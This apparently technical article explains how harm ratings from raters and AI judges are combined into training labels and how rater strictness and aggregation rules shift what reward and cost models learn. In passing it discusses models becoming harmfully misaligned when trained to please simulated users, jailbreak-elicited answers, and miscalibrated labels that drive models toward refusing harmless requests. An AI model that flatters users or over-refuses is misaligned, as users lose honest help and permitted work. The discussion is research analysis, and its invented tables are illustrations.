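In the invented table below, rater J is strict and rates every prompt 10 points above its true severity, while rater K is permissive and rates every prompt 10 points below it. J happened to get the milder prompts, and only prompt 4 went to both.

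| Prompt | True severity | Rater J | Rater K | Plain mean | Mean standard score | Corrected for strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | – | 30 | −1.34 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | – | 40 | −0.45 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | – | 50 | 0.45 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | – | 50 | 50 | −0.45 | 60 |
| 6 | 70 | – | 60 | 60 | 0.45 | 70 |
| 7 | 80 | – | 70 | 70 | 1.34 | 80 |

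The plain means don't separate prompts 3, 4 and 5. Standardising is worse because it ranks prompt 3 above prompt 5, which is 20 points more severe. J's ratings average 45 and K's average 55, so standardising treats the strict rater as the permissive one.

The strictness correction uses the prompt that both raters saw. J rated it 20 points higher than K, so the developer subtracts 10 from all of J's ratings and adds 10 to all of K's. With more raters and more shared prompts, the developer can estimate the corrections with a least-squares fit. It finds a severity *v* for each prompt and a strictness *b* for each rater that make *v* + *b* as close as possible to the ratings, with the *b* values averaging zero.

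A correction based on one shared prompt is unreliable. If K had carelessly rated prompt 4 at 60, J and K would have looked equally strict, and the developer would have corrected nothing. Using several shared prompts, spread over the scale, makes this error much less likely.

Random assignment also helps standardising, but the benefit grows slowly as each rater sees more prompts. If prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points and each rater gets 20 at random, chance alone shifts a rater's average by about 7 points. Real differences in how harshly raters score appear to be around 14 points in PluriHarms, so standardising would correct those differences while adding a smaller error.

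Standardising also inflates the ratings of people who hardly distinguish between prompts. Rater C in the first section rated everything from 35 to 55, while rater A used 0 to 90. After standardising, a five-point slip by C counts as much as a 21-point slip by A. The developer still needs a cut-off, because a standard score of zero only means that a prompt is average for that rater, and the prompt could be a question about the weather or a bomb recipe.

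### Four raters with different levels and the same order

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft test of how language models treat people with disabilities, provides a real case of raters who differ in how high they score overall. Four raters with lived experience of disability each rated all 175 prompts for harm from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet their rankings of the 12 harm categories had a correlation of 0.99, which leaves room for little more than one pair of adjacent categories to swap places.

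Shifting each rater's scores by a fixed amount would remove most of the differences between these category averages. Standardising would be safe here too, since all four raters saw every prompt. Without either correction, a panel of the two stricter raters would label many more prompts harmful than a panel of the other two.

But averages over whole categories can hide disagreement about single items. The same raters judged 525 responses from three language models as harmful or safe, with two raters per response. They disagreed on 27% of the responses, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31, ranging from 0.10 to 0.72. For responses in the "pity and glorification" category, kappa was 0.09, barely better than chance. Responses can be harder to judge than prompts, and some of the disagreement must come from raters having different thresholds. Even so, a correction that works on category averages may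 do little for the individual labels used to train a reward model.

### Models of rater error

A different approach treats each item as either truly harmful or truly safe and estimates how often each rater is wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this method for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

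In the two-class version, each rater has two rates: how often they flag harmful items and how often they flag safe ones. If *π* is the share of items that are harmful, the probability that a particular item is harmful is

*π* × *H* / (*π* × *H* + (1 − *π*) × *S*)

where *H* is the probability of the panel's ratings if the item is harmful and *S* is their probability if it is safe. The developer knows neither the true classes nor the raters' rates, so the algorithm alternates between them:

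1. Give every item a provisional probability of being harmful, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate *π* and each rater's two rates.
3. Use the rates to recalculate each item's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose one rater flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of safe ones, while two others each flag 40% of harmful items and 5% of safe ones. If only the first rater flags an item, a majority vote labels it safe. If half of all items are harmful, the formula gives the item an 88% chance of being harmful, because the other two raters miss 60% of harmful items. If only 10% of items are harmful, the chance falls to 44%. The label therefore depends on the share of items that are harmful as well as on the raters.

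This method can preserve the judgement of a lone rater who has been right before, but it can't do much about a harm that most raters fail to recognize. Suppose ten raters each mislabel 5% of ordinary harmful items and 5% of ordinary safe ones, and only three of them know a certain drug slang term. When those three flag a prompt that uses it, the formula gives a chance of harm below one in 100,000, because it treats the seven misses as independent judgements. A majority vote would also have labelled the prompt safe, but it wouldn't have implied that the label was almost certainly correct.

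Developers can look for this failure by checking whether raters' supposed errors cluster. If the same three people keep "wrongly" flagging the same kind of prompt, they probably know or believe something that the others don't.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, proposed a model aimed at people who click through a task for the money. On each item, a rater either gives the true label, with probability *θ*, or "spams", which means drawing a label from a personal distribution *ξ* that ignores the item. The probability of a rating is then

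*θ* × (1 if the rating is the true label, otherwise 0) + (1 − *θ*) × *ξ*(rating)

This is the same mixture as the formula for careless ratings, with a separate careless share for each rater. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks, such as deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, with ten raters per item. The model's labels were 93%, 94% and 99% accurate, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority votes. The estimated *θ* correlated at about 0.9 with raters' true accuracy on all three tasks. On one task, raters' average kappa with each other correlated with their true accuracy at only 0.13.

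MACE assumes that raters always give the correct label when they try. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of real raters and say they assumed it to keep the model simple. For harm ratings, the assumption means MACE can misclassify a permissive rater as a lazy one. A rater might read every item carefully, flag half of those the model counts as harmful and never flag a safe one. The best fit for this rater is a *θ* of 0.5 and a spamming habit of always answering "safe". With only two classes, the same behaviour in the Dawid–Skene model would be a 50% miss rate with no false alarms. Both descriptions have the same effect on the labels, but a developer who uses *θ* to decide whom to rehire would lose a conscientious rater.

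All these models need plenty of data. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six of them and found that models with separate parameters for each rater generally did better, but could overfit when each rater's parameters were estimated independently. The largest dataset had four classes, so the Dawid–Skene model had to estimate 12 rates for each rater, but the median rater had labelled only 13 items. A hierarchical version deals with this by pulling each rater's rates towards the average of all raters, most strongly for raters with few labels. Paun and colleagues also hid a fifth of each rater's labels at a time and checked how well the models predicted them, which is a useful test when the correct answers are unknown.

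The Dawid–Skene model and MACE both need ratings in discrete classes, so a developer using a 0–100 slider first has to divide the scale. Ratings of 49 and 51 may then count as opposite answers.

### Models of severity and strictness

Latent-severity models place each item on a continuous scale of harm instead of assuming it has one correct class. Like the least-squares correction, they estimate each item's position and the raters' strictness together, but they also account for the ends of the scale.

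Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied such a model on a large scale. In their Measuring Hate Speech project, 11,143 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered ten questions about each comment they saw, covering features such as insult, disrespect and violence. The 50,070 comments came from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The many-facet Rasch model describes each answer as

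log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

The left side is the log of the odds that a rater chooses answer *k* rather than the one below it. On the right side, *θ* is the comment's hatefulness, *δ* is how hard it is to get a high answer on that question, *α* is specific to the rater, and *τ*ₖ is how hard it is to reach answer *k*. Kennedy and colleagues call *α* severity, but the formula subtracts it, so a rater with a high *α* gives lower answers and is permissive in the sense used here.

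For a yes-or-no question with *δ* and *τ* at zero, a comment with a *θ* of 1 gets a "yes" 88% of the time from a rater with an *α* of −1, 73% from a rater at 0, and 50% from a rater at 1. The model therefore predicts that these raters will disagree, and it would fit badly if they always agreed.

The model can compare two raters only if they rated some of the same comments or are linked by shared comments through other raters. The researchers gave each worker 26 comments, six of which came from a common reference set that ranged from supportive to genocidal speech. They sorted the other comments into groups of four, also spread over that range, and put each group in four different batches, so no worker could end up with only mild comments, as rater J did above.

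After removing raters whose answers fitted the model poorly, they reported a reliability of 94% for both the comments' scores and the raters' strictness. Reliability here is the share of variation in the estimates that isn't estimation error. The figures may be somewhat too high because the ten questions overlap. For instance, answers about violence and genocide had a correlation of 0.93, so a rater's 260 answers contain less information than 260 independent judgements would.

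The project's researchers trained neural networks to predict Rasch scores from a comment's text. The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.843 with the Rasch scores, and those of a simpler network that predicted the score directly had a correlation of 0.839. These results show that the scores are learnable, but the project doesn't test whether they make better training labels than plain averages.

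The project shifted attention from whether raters agree with each other to whether each rater is consistent. Kennedy and colleagues hold that raters with very different standards can all be useful, as long as each one applies their own standard consistently.

An ordered-probit model takes a similar approach for rating scales, adding each rater's strictness to the private views in the earlier example of items A and B. It can undo the reversal in that example if it also estimates how widely views of each item vary, but estimating this spread for every item would take far more than five ratings each.

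A slider needs something else, and Zhang and colleagues built their model of careless answers on a suitable base. Attentive answers follow a beta distribution whose average is an S-shaped function of the person's attitude and the question's difficulty. For harm ratings, a developer could put the prompt's severity *v* and the rater's strictness *b* in their place:

expected rating = 100 / (1 + e^−(*v* + *b*))

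With a *b* of 0.5, a strict rater gives an average of 62 to a prompt that a typical rater scores 50, but only 94 to one that a typical rater scores 90, whereas the plain strictness correction would turn a permissive rater's 95 into 105. However, the beta distribution excludes ratings of exactly 0 and 100, which are natural answers for a weather question and a bomb recipe respectively. The developer has to move those ratings slightly inwards and check that the size of the adjustment doesn't affect the results.

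The part of the model that handles carelessness would probably work less well on harm ratings, because they lack the reversed questions that Zhang and colleagues recommend for telling careless people from attentive ones.

In their basic form, all these models give each rater a single strictness value. Kim and colleagues report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that person's own experience of disability, which suggests that strictness can vary by theme. Suppose a rater with low vision rates prompts about vision 2 points higher than others do and agrees with them about everything else. If a fifth of the prompts concern vision, the model gives this rater a strictness of 0.4 and subtracts it from all of their ratings. The vision ratings are then still 1.6 points too high, and the rest are 0.4 too low. A separate strictness value for each theme would fix this, but each rater would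 then need to have enough prompts in common with other raters in every theme.

### Testing whether scores follow severity

Shifting or stretching a group's ratings assumes that a higher score from that group means more severe harm. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) test that assumption in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*. They let each rater have their own thresholds for the scores from 0 to 4, and use safe-or-unsafe labels from trained experts as the reference.

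Their first measure starts by taking the items at each exact score and finding the share that the experts call unsafe. This share should rise with every step up the scale. The two groups in this example are invented.

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Second group | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |

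Calculating the *monotonic precision area* starts with subtracting the highest share up to each lower score from each score's own share. For the first group at score 2, that gives (0.5 − 0.1) + (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6. The results for all scores add up to 4.0, and dividing by 6, the maximum on this scale, gives 0.67. The second group loses points because its 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing, and shifting or stretching the scores can't recover a distinction the raters didn't make.

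The second measure, *weighted recall area*, is in effect the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. Mishra and colleagues combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. In their simulations, lowering some high scores hardly affected the first measure but reduced the second. Using the scores above 0 at random for severe items did the opposite, and barely changed standard rank correlations.

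On DIVE, the dataset of generated images, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision areas, although they separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups. For East Asian raters as a whole, scores of 1 to 3 didn't consistently indicate a higher chance that the experts would call an image unsafe. Raters of all backgrounds followed the experts less closely on bias than on sexual or violent images.

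These groups' low scores may reflect a consistent but different idea of severity rather than less careful rating, because the scores are measured against the experts' policy. Only about four of the five experts agreed on a typical image. The smallest groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender together, had only about one rater per image, so their results partly reflect individual raters.

Mishra and colleagues suggest recruiting more raters from groups that respond strongly to severity. If expert ratings are the reference, this would bring the public panel closer to the experts and defeat much of the purpose of asking the public. For future work, they propose using the other raters as the reference, which would avoid that problem but still penalize a minority with its own view.

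### Noise or minority judgement

Whether to correct or remove an unusual rating depends on what it represents. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an answer shouldn't count as a preference if the rater has no stable view. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. If raters have no opinion on a question, averaging many of their answers doesn't recover one.

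They propose excluding or down-weighting answers that don't reflect a view, treating views formed on the spot with caution, and fixing the questions that confused people. They would still keep some answers that vary. They count preferring one response in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, and accept that training on it can be reasonable.

Critics of filtering worry that it could exclude raters who see a harm that others miss. In one failure that Kim and colleagues describe, a Deaf user asks about careers and gets a list of jobs that Deaf people can have. A hearing rater might well consider that answer helpful.

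Their figures suggest how many harmful responses a filter on disagreement could remove. Two raters agreed on 382 responses and called 17.5% of them harmful. A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed responses and called 40% of those harmful. Dropping the disputed responses would therefore remove 57 of the 124 responses finally labelled harmful, or 46%. This is only a rough guide, because the disputed labels came from one person, whose expertise was in provoking models into bad behaviour. Still, harmful responses seem to be much more common among disputed items, so a filter that looks neutral would make the dataset appear safer.

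Filtering raters by disagreement also has no natural stopping point. Hovy and colleagues note that removing the rater who agrees least with the others always raises agreement, until only one rater is left and agreement is perfect.

With one round of ratings from a small panel, nobody can tell whether a particular dissenter made a mistake or holds a different view. Muhumuza and colleagues, who are sympathetic to minority views, concede that a two-to-one split in their data could mean that one person misread the post. Asking the dissenter to rate the post again helps, because the new rating can be compared with that person's first rating instead of with the panel's.

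| Rater | Rating on a repeat | Compared with the panel | Repeat check | Filter on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | changes | often differs | removes | removes |
| Recognizes an insult that others miss | same | differs | keeps | removes |
| Answers "safe" to everything, when most items are safe | same | usually agrees | keeps | keeps |
| Counts a distorted image as harmful | same | differs | keeps | removes |

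The second row gives the best reason for repeat checks. The rater in the third row is easy to catch with a few obviously harmful items. The rater in the fourth is harder to catch because, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, consistency checks can't detect someone who steadily applies a different meaning of the word in the question.

Raters do interpret harm differently. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read 5,372 comments that the DIVE raters left about generated images. Some raters treated poor image quality, distorted faces or a mismatch with the prompt as part of the harm. A distorted face can be upsetting, so these raters didn't simply misunderstand the task, but distortion may not be the kind of harm the developer wants a model to avoid. A third of the raters left no comments, so the comments can't show how common these interpretations are.

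A developer can find consistent differences in meaning by comparing raters who are equally strict overall and looking for items that one group rates much higher. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. The developer can then interview 10 to 20 raters to find out why, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for important datasets.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to recover each rater's reasons from labels alone. They describe each text by which of 483 concepts it contains, such as ammunition, then fit a simple model for each rater that predicts "safe" unless certain concepts are present. The fitted models predicted AI judges' labels with over 80% accuracy. Comparing two raters' models can suggest whether the raters misunderstood the task, read an ambiguous policy differently or hold different values. Misunderstandings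 call for training, ambiguous policies for clearer wording, and different values for a decision about whose to follow, but a majority vote treats all three alike. The method can't reveal a reason that isn't among its concepts, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell an ambiguous policy from a difference in values.

There is also evidence that some disagreement is stable. Li and colleagues found that predictions tailored to individual PluriHarms raters were more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which wouldn't happen if raters differed only at random. However, part of the gain may come from some raters being stricter than others, without any deeper difference in values.

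A developer who uses repeat checks should keep them separate from measures of disagreement between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest down-weighting items whose ratings vary a lot, whether within one rater or across raters. But variation across raters includes the minority judgements that repeat checks are meant to protect.

None of the studies described here shows that filtering raters by consistency produces a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open empirical question and didn't train a reward model to test it. Because removing any raters leaves less data, a fair test would compare a model trained on the consistent raters' labels with one trained on labels from an equally large random selection of raters. It would also need to evaluate both models against something other than the consistent raters' own labels, which would favor the filtered model.

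## What the reward model learns from the combined label

A reward model learns to predict labels from text. The damage from a consistent error in those labels depends on the kind of label and on how later training uses the model's score.

### Ratings, classes and shares

The simplest reward model predicts a rating and learns by minimizing the average squared gap between its score and the label. For items it can't tell apart, the best score is the mean of their labels. If 1,000 similar prompts should be rated 60 and their labels are off by random amounts that average zero, the model learns roughly 60. If the labels are also 7 points too low on average, it learns roughly 53, and more data brings it closer to 53.

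The model learns the mean of its labels, even if each label is a median. In the earlier example, 70% of people rate the prompt 10 and 30% rate it 90. The population median is 10, but the medians of five-rater panels average 23, so the model learns 23. Minimizing the absolute gap between prediction and label would instead give 10. If the labels are panel means, the target is 34 whether each prompt has one rater or five. Smaller panels make those labels noisier, but more prompts can make up for that.

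When the labels are classes, the model outputs a probability of harm. Its penalty is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual label. For a group of similar items, the output that minimizes the average penalty is the share of them labelled harmful. With majority labels, this share is the chance that a panel votes "harmful", which is closer to 0 or 1 than the share of individual raters who flag the items.

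A *soft label* is the share of raters who flag an item as harmful, and a model trained on soft labels learns to predict that share. Training on every rater's label separately gives the same result if all items have the same number of raters. Otherwise, items with more raters count for more.

In the table, a vendor's raters flag two prompts 10 percentage points less often than the intended population would. Each panel has five raters. Those who flag a prompt rate it 90, and the others rate it 10.

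| Training label | Borderline prompt: population → vendor | Clear prompt: population → vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 54 → 46 | 86 → 78 |
| Median rating | 57 → 43 | 90 → 88 |
| Majority class | 59% → 41% | 99.9% → 97% |
| Share of raters who flag | 55% → 45% | 95% → 85% |

Means and shares pass the vendor's full bias to the reward model on both prompts. Majority labels almost hide the bias on the clear prompt but nearly double it on the borderline one, where the more likely label changes from harmful to safe. Larger panels make the shift on the borderline prompt bigger. With 101 raters per prompt, the model's output for that prompt would fall from about 84% to 16%.

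Random labeling errors also matter less when they are symmetric. If 10% of all labels flip regardless of class, an item that should get a 90% probability of harm gets 82%, one that should get 10% gets 18%, and one at 50% stays there. But if 30% of harmful labels flip to safe and no safe labels flip to harmful, an item at 70% falls to 49%, and the model classifies it as safe at the usual 50% cut-off.

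### When a constant shift is harmless

In the last stage of training, the language model usually learns from differences between its own answers. *Judging the Judges*, for example, samples eight answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If the reward model scores every answer 7 points too low, the subtraction removes the error. It also removes errors that differ between prompts, as long as the error is the same for all answers to one prompt.

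Uniform shrinkage can affect training because developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to stop the language model from drifting too far from where it started. If careless ratings shrink all differences in reward by 30%, the penalty becomes relatively stronger, as though the developer had raised its weight by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7). Some methods, including the one in *Judging the Judges*, also divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes the shrinkage.

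A shift in the ratings distorts training when it affects some answers more than others. Suppose raters skim long technical answers and rate their harmfulness 15 points too low, but rate refusals correctly. If a technical answer should score 40 and a refusal 5, the reward model learns a gap of 20 points instead of 35. Training will then favour the technical answer more than it should.

Even a constant shift matters if the developer compares the score with a fixed number, for example to block every answer above 50 or to set a limit on harm.

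### How a moved zero changes what a safety limit allows

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set such a limit with a cost model like the one in BeaverTails. Raters label each response safe or harmful and also choose the more harmful of two responses to the same prompt. For each pair, the cost model minimizes

−log σ(*C*₁ − *C*₂) − log σ(*s*₁*C*₁) − log σ(*s*₂*C*₂)

where *C*₁ is the cost of the response that raters found more harmful, *C*₂ is the cost of the other one, and σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^−*x*). Each *s* is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe.

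The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding a constant to both leaves it unchanged. Only the safe-or-harmful labels determine where zero is. Dai and colleagues describe using these labels as comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies on the boundary between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. With these labels alone, the cost model would learn the log of the odds that a rater calls the response harmful, which is zero when half of raters do.

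Ideally, Dai and colleagues would require every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limit the average cost instead. Training raises the weight on cost while the average is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

Suppose a language model can answer a risky prompt in four ways, with these invented scores:

- a refusal, with a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −1.5
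- a cautious answer, with a helpfulness of 4 and a cost of −0.5
- partial instructions, with a helpfulness of 6 and a cost of 0.25
- full instructions, with a helpfulness of 7 and a cost of 1

The table shows what each rule favours when strict or permissive labels shift every cost by 0.75. With this shift, 68% of strict raters or 32% of permissive ones flag a response that half the intended population would flag. The last column uses helpfulness minus twice the cost, with no limit.

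| Shift in every cost | Every response must cost 0 or less | Average cost must be 0 or less | Fixed weight of 2 on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.75 (strict labels) | refusal | 25% refusals, 75% cautious answers | partial instructions |
| None | cautious answer | 33% cautious answers, 67% partial instructions | partial instructions |
| −0.75 (permissive labels) | partial instructions | 33% partial instructions, 67% full instructions | partial instructions |

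The fixed weight gives the same result in every row because it only compares responses. With a limit on the average, permissive labels move the language model from never giving full instructions to giving them two-thirds of the time. The four costs are in the right order in every row, so a test that checks only the cost model's ranking of responses would miss the problem.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the limit as an average cost of at most *d*, so lowering every cost by 0.75 has the same effect as raising *d* by 0.75. A developer who knows the size of the shift can undo it by changing the limit, but only if the shift is the same for all responses.

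Safe RLHF labels responses by applying the criterion rule to 14 categories of harm. With the 2% chance of a mistaken "yes" assumed earlier, raters would wrongly flag about 25% of the responses they should pass. A response that 34% of careful raters would flag would then be flagged half the time and get a cost of zero. Costs would rise much more for clearly safe responses than for clearly harmful ones, so changing the limit couldn't fully correct the error.

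*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors to Safe RLHF, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. This guarantee can protect against an unlucky sample of responses, but it can't reveal that the cost model's zero is in the wrong place.

### Ratings and choices can disagree

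Many developers ask raters which of two responses is better instead of using a rating scale. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual model for these choices. It sets the probability of choosing A over B to σ(*u*_A − *u*_B), where *u* is a response's score and σ is the logistic function. For harm, a higher score can mean a safer response.

Having raters choose the safer of two responses removes differences in strictness, because a rater who gives every response 10 extra points for harm still picks the same one. This makes some of the earlier corrections for raters unnecessary, but the developer can't learn from the choices alone whether either response is safe enough.

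They also give more influence to decisive raters. Suppose half the raters find A safer by one unit and the other half find B safer by one unit. The first half choose decisively, with a sensitivity of 4, so they pick A with probability σ(4), or 98%. The second half choose erratically, with a sensitivity of 0.5, so they pick A with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%.

If everyone had rated the responses instead of choosing between them, with errors that average zero, A and B would tie. The pooled choices favour A 68% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of about 0.75 (the log of 0.68 ÷ 0.32). A would still be favoured if the decisive raters made up only 21% of the panel.

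Inverse-variance weighting also favours the surest raters, but there the developer decides to apply it.

### What choices reveal when raters differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem in general. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what they were asked to judge, or a random error. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though low-income students lose much more from this than the others gain.

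When preferences depend on context hidden from the model, such as who the rater is, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a rater prefers a response to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a model that can give each response any score. Training on ratings with squared error would instead recover each response's mean rating.

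The two methods can produce very different rankings. In this invented example, 40% of raters recognize that response A contains a dangerous instruction. The last two columns show how often raters judge each response safer than another.

| Response | Harm rating from 60% of raters | Harm rating from 40% of raters | Mean rating | Only A and B compared | All four compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
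| A | 10 | 90 | 42 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | – | 47% |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | – | 13% |

By mean rating, A is the most harmful of the four responses. If the developer compares only A and B, A ranks as less harmful because 60% of raters choose it, and their choices don't show that they see a gap of 10 points while the other 40% see one of 70. Adding C and D puts B ahead of A, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B. The learned order therefore depends on which other responses the developer includes.

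Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model. If the 60% in the example pretended that D was safer than C and C safer than B, A would come first.

As an alternative, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. The method detected the conflict without information about which goal each comparison concerned. Treating responses with uncertain scores more cautiously (discussed in the next section) also made the model much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

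That dataset combines two openly different instructions. Raters who share an instruction but have different thresholds for harmfulness may be harder to detect. A developer also can't tell what caused a wide range of scores from the range alone, since random errors count as hidden context too. They would still need repeated ratings to tell careless raters from raters who disagree with each other.

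### One label for a contested pair

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, point out that one choice reveals little about a contested pair. If 60% of people prefer A, the ideal training loss gives A's win a weight of 0.6 and B's win 0.4, but most datasets record one winner with a weight of 1. Lin and colleagues calculate that when the true share of people who prefer A is between 30% and 70%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required.

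Whether keeping only the winner of each pair biases the reward model depends on how the winner is chosen. If about 60% of raters would pick response A over response B, and one random rater labels each pair, A wins about 60% of similar pairs, so the labels are noisy but correct on average. If a large panel decides by majority vote instead, A wins nearly all of them, and the model learns a much bigger gap between the responses than raters see.

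To fix this, they train a first reward model, remove the pairs whose two responses it scores similarly, and train again. To check that these pairs are contested, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. All 12 judgments agreed on fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest score gaps, and on more than half in the fifth with the largest.

Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them. They calculate one of their measures, calibrated accuracy, from the reward model's own score gaps, so it partly measures the model's confidence. They also had GPT-4 judge the final answers. For harm data, the filter has the same drawback as dropping disputed items, because a pair can look contested when most raters have missed something dangerous.

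### An experiment with five combining rules

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how the combining rule affects a trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 different responses had 3.1 raters each on average, and raters disagreed about 85% of the time.

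The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored how toxic the models' answers were. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. I calculated the number of labels in the table from the size of the dataset.

| Combining rule | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
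|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | at most 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater only | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information and that a majority vote discards it. But the rules for combining ratings produce very different amounts of training data. The researchers don't mention equalizing those amounts for this comparison, although they did so when comparing demographic groups. Full agreement may have done poorly largely because it produced one-twentieth as many labels.

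The comparison between the average and the majority vote is more informative, because both give at most one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than the majority vote did, about twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's (0.035). Keeping every rating used three times as many labels as averaging but did only slightly better, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain all the differences between methods. The majority vote was barely better than taking the first rater's answer, perhaps because three people using a five-point scale can easily all choose different categories, which leaves no majority.

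The number of points on the scale mattered too. With every rating kept, toxicity fell by 0.242 on the five-point scale, by 0.225 when the researchers merged the answers into three categories, and by 0.198 when they merged them into two. The two-category version also dropped neutral answers, so it again had less data.

These results have two further limits. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, so errors may spread differently in the training described above. They also counted lower toxicity as better, but overly strict labels can lower toxicity too, and the comparison didn't measure whether the models became less helpful or refused harmless requests.

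### AI judges with the right order and the wrong level

An AI judge can rank responses as well as a person does and still rate them all too low. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained language models to please simulated users and used GPT-4.1-mini to score how harmful the models' responses were. To check the judge, all three rated 150 responses themselves without seeing its scores.

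The judge's ranking had an average correlation of 0.831 with the human ratings, compared with 0.822 between one human and the other two. But in two of the three settings, both about giving personal advice, the judge rated responses as less harmful than the humans did. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use its scores to track changes during training and warn against treating them as absolute levels of harm.

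Such a judge could work well for comparing answers to the same prompt, because its leniency would cancel out, but it would be a poor source of labels for a cost model with a limit. The leniency also appeared in only some settings, so applying one correction to all prompts would make the judge too strict in the third setting, political questions.

If a developer uses several judges, the same judges should score every answer to a prompt. Suppose one judge scores 10 points lower than another. If each judge scores half the answers, subtracting the group's average no longer removes the difference, and training rewards answers partly for being assigned to the lenient judge.

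### Averaging judges or dropping disputed answers

*Judging the Judges* tested both approaches by training a small language model on medical questions with rewards from AI judges, then measuring the quality of its answers on the HealthBench test.

| Judges | How their scores were combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | one judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | one judge | 0.338 |
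| GPT-4o-mini | one judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | average, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

A plain average of two judges' ratings did worse than the better judge alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised the score by 0.04. Confidence weighting didn't help without this filter.

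The size of the filter's benefit is uncertain. On a sample of 1,000 test questions, the score was 0.314 with no filter, 0.330 when the filter dropped 5% of answers, and 0.273 when it dropped 2%. There is no obvious reason why dropping the most disputed 2% would lower the score so much when dropping 5% raises it, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. The researchers also chose the best threshold using questions from the same test. On science questions, where they trained each version five times, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither the medical nor the science test measures how well a model avoids harm.

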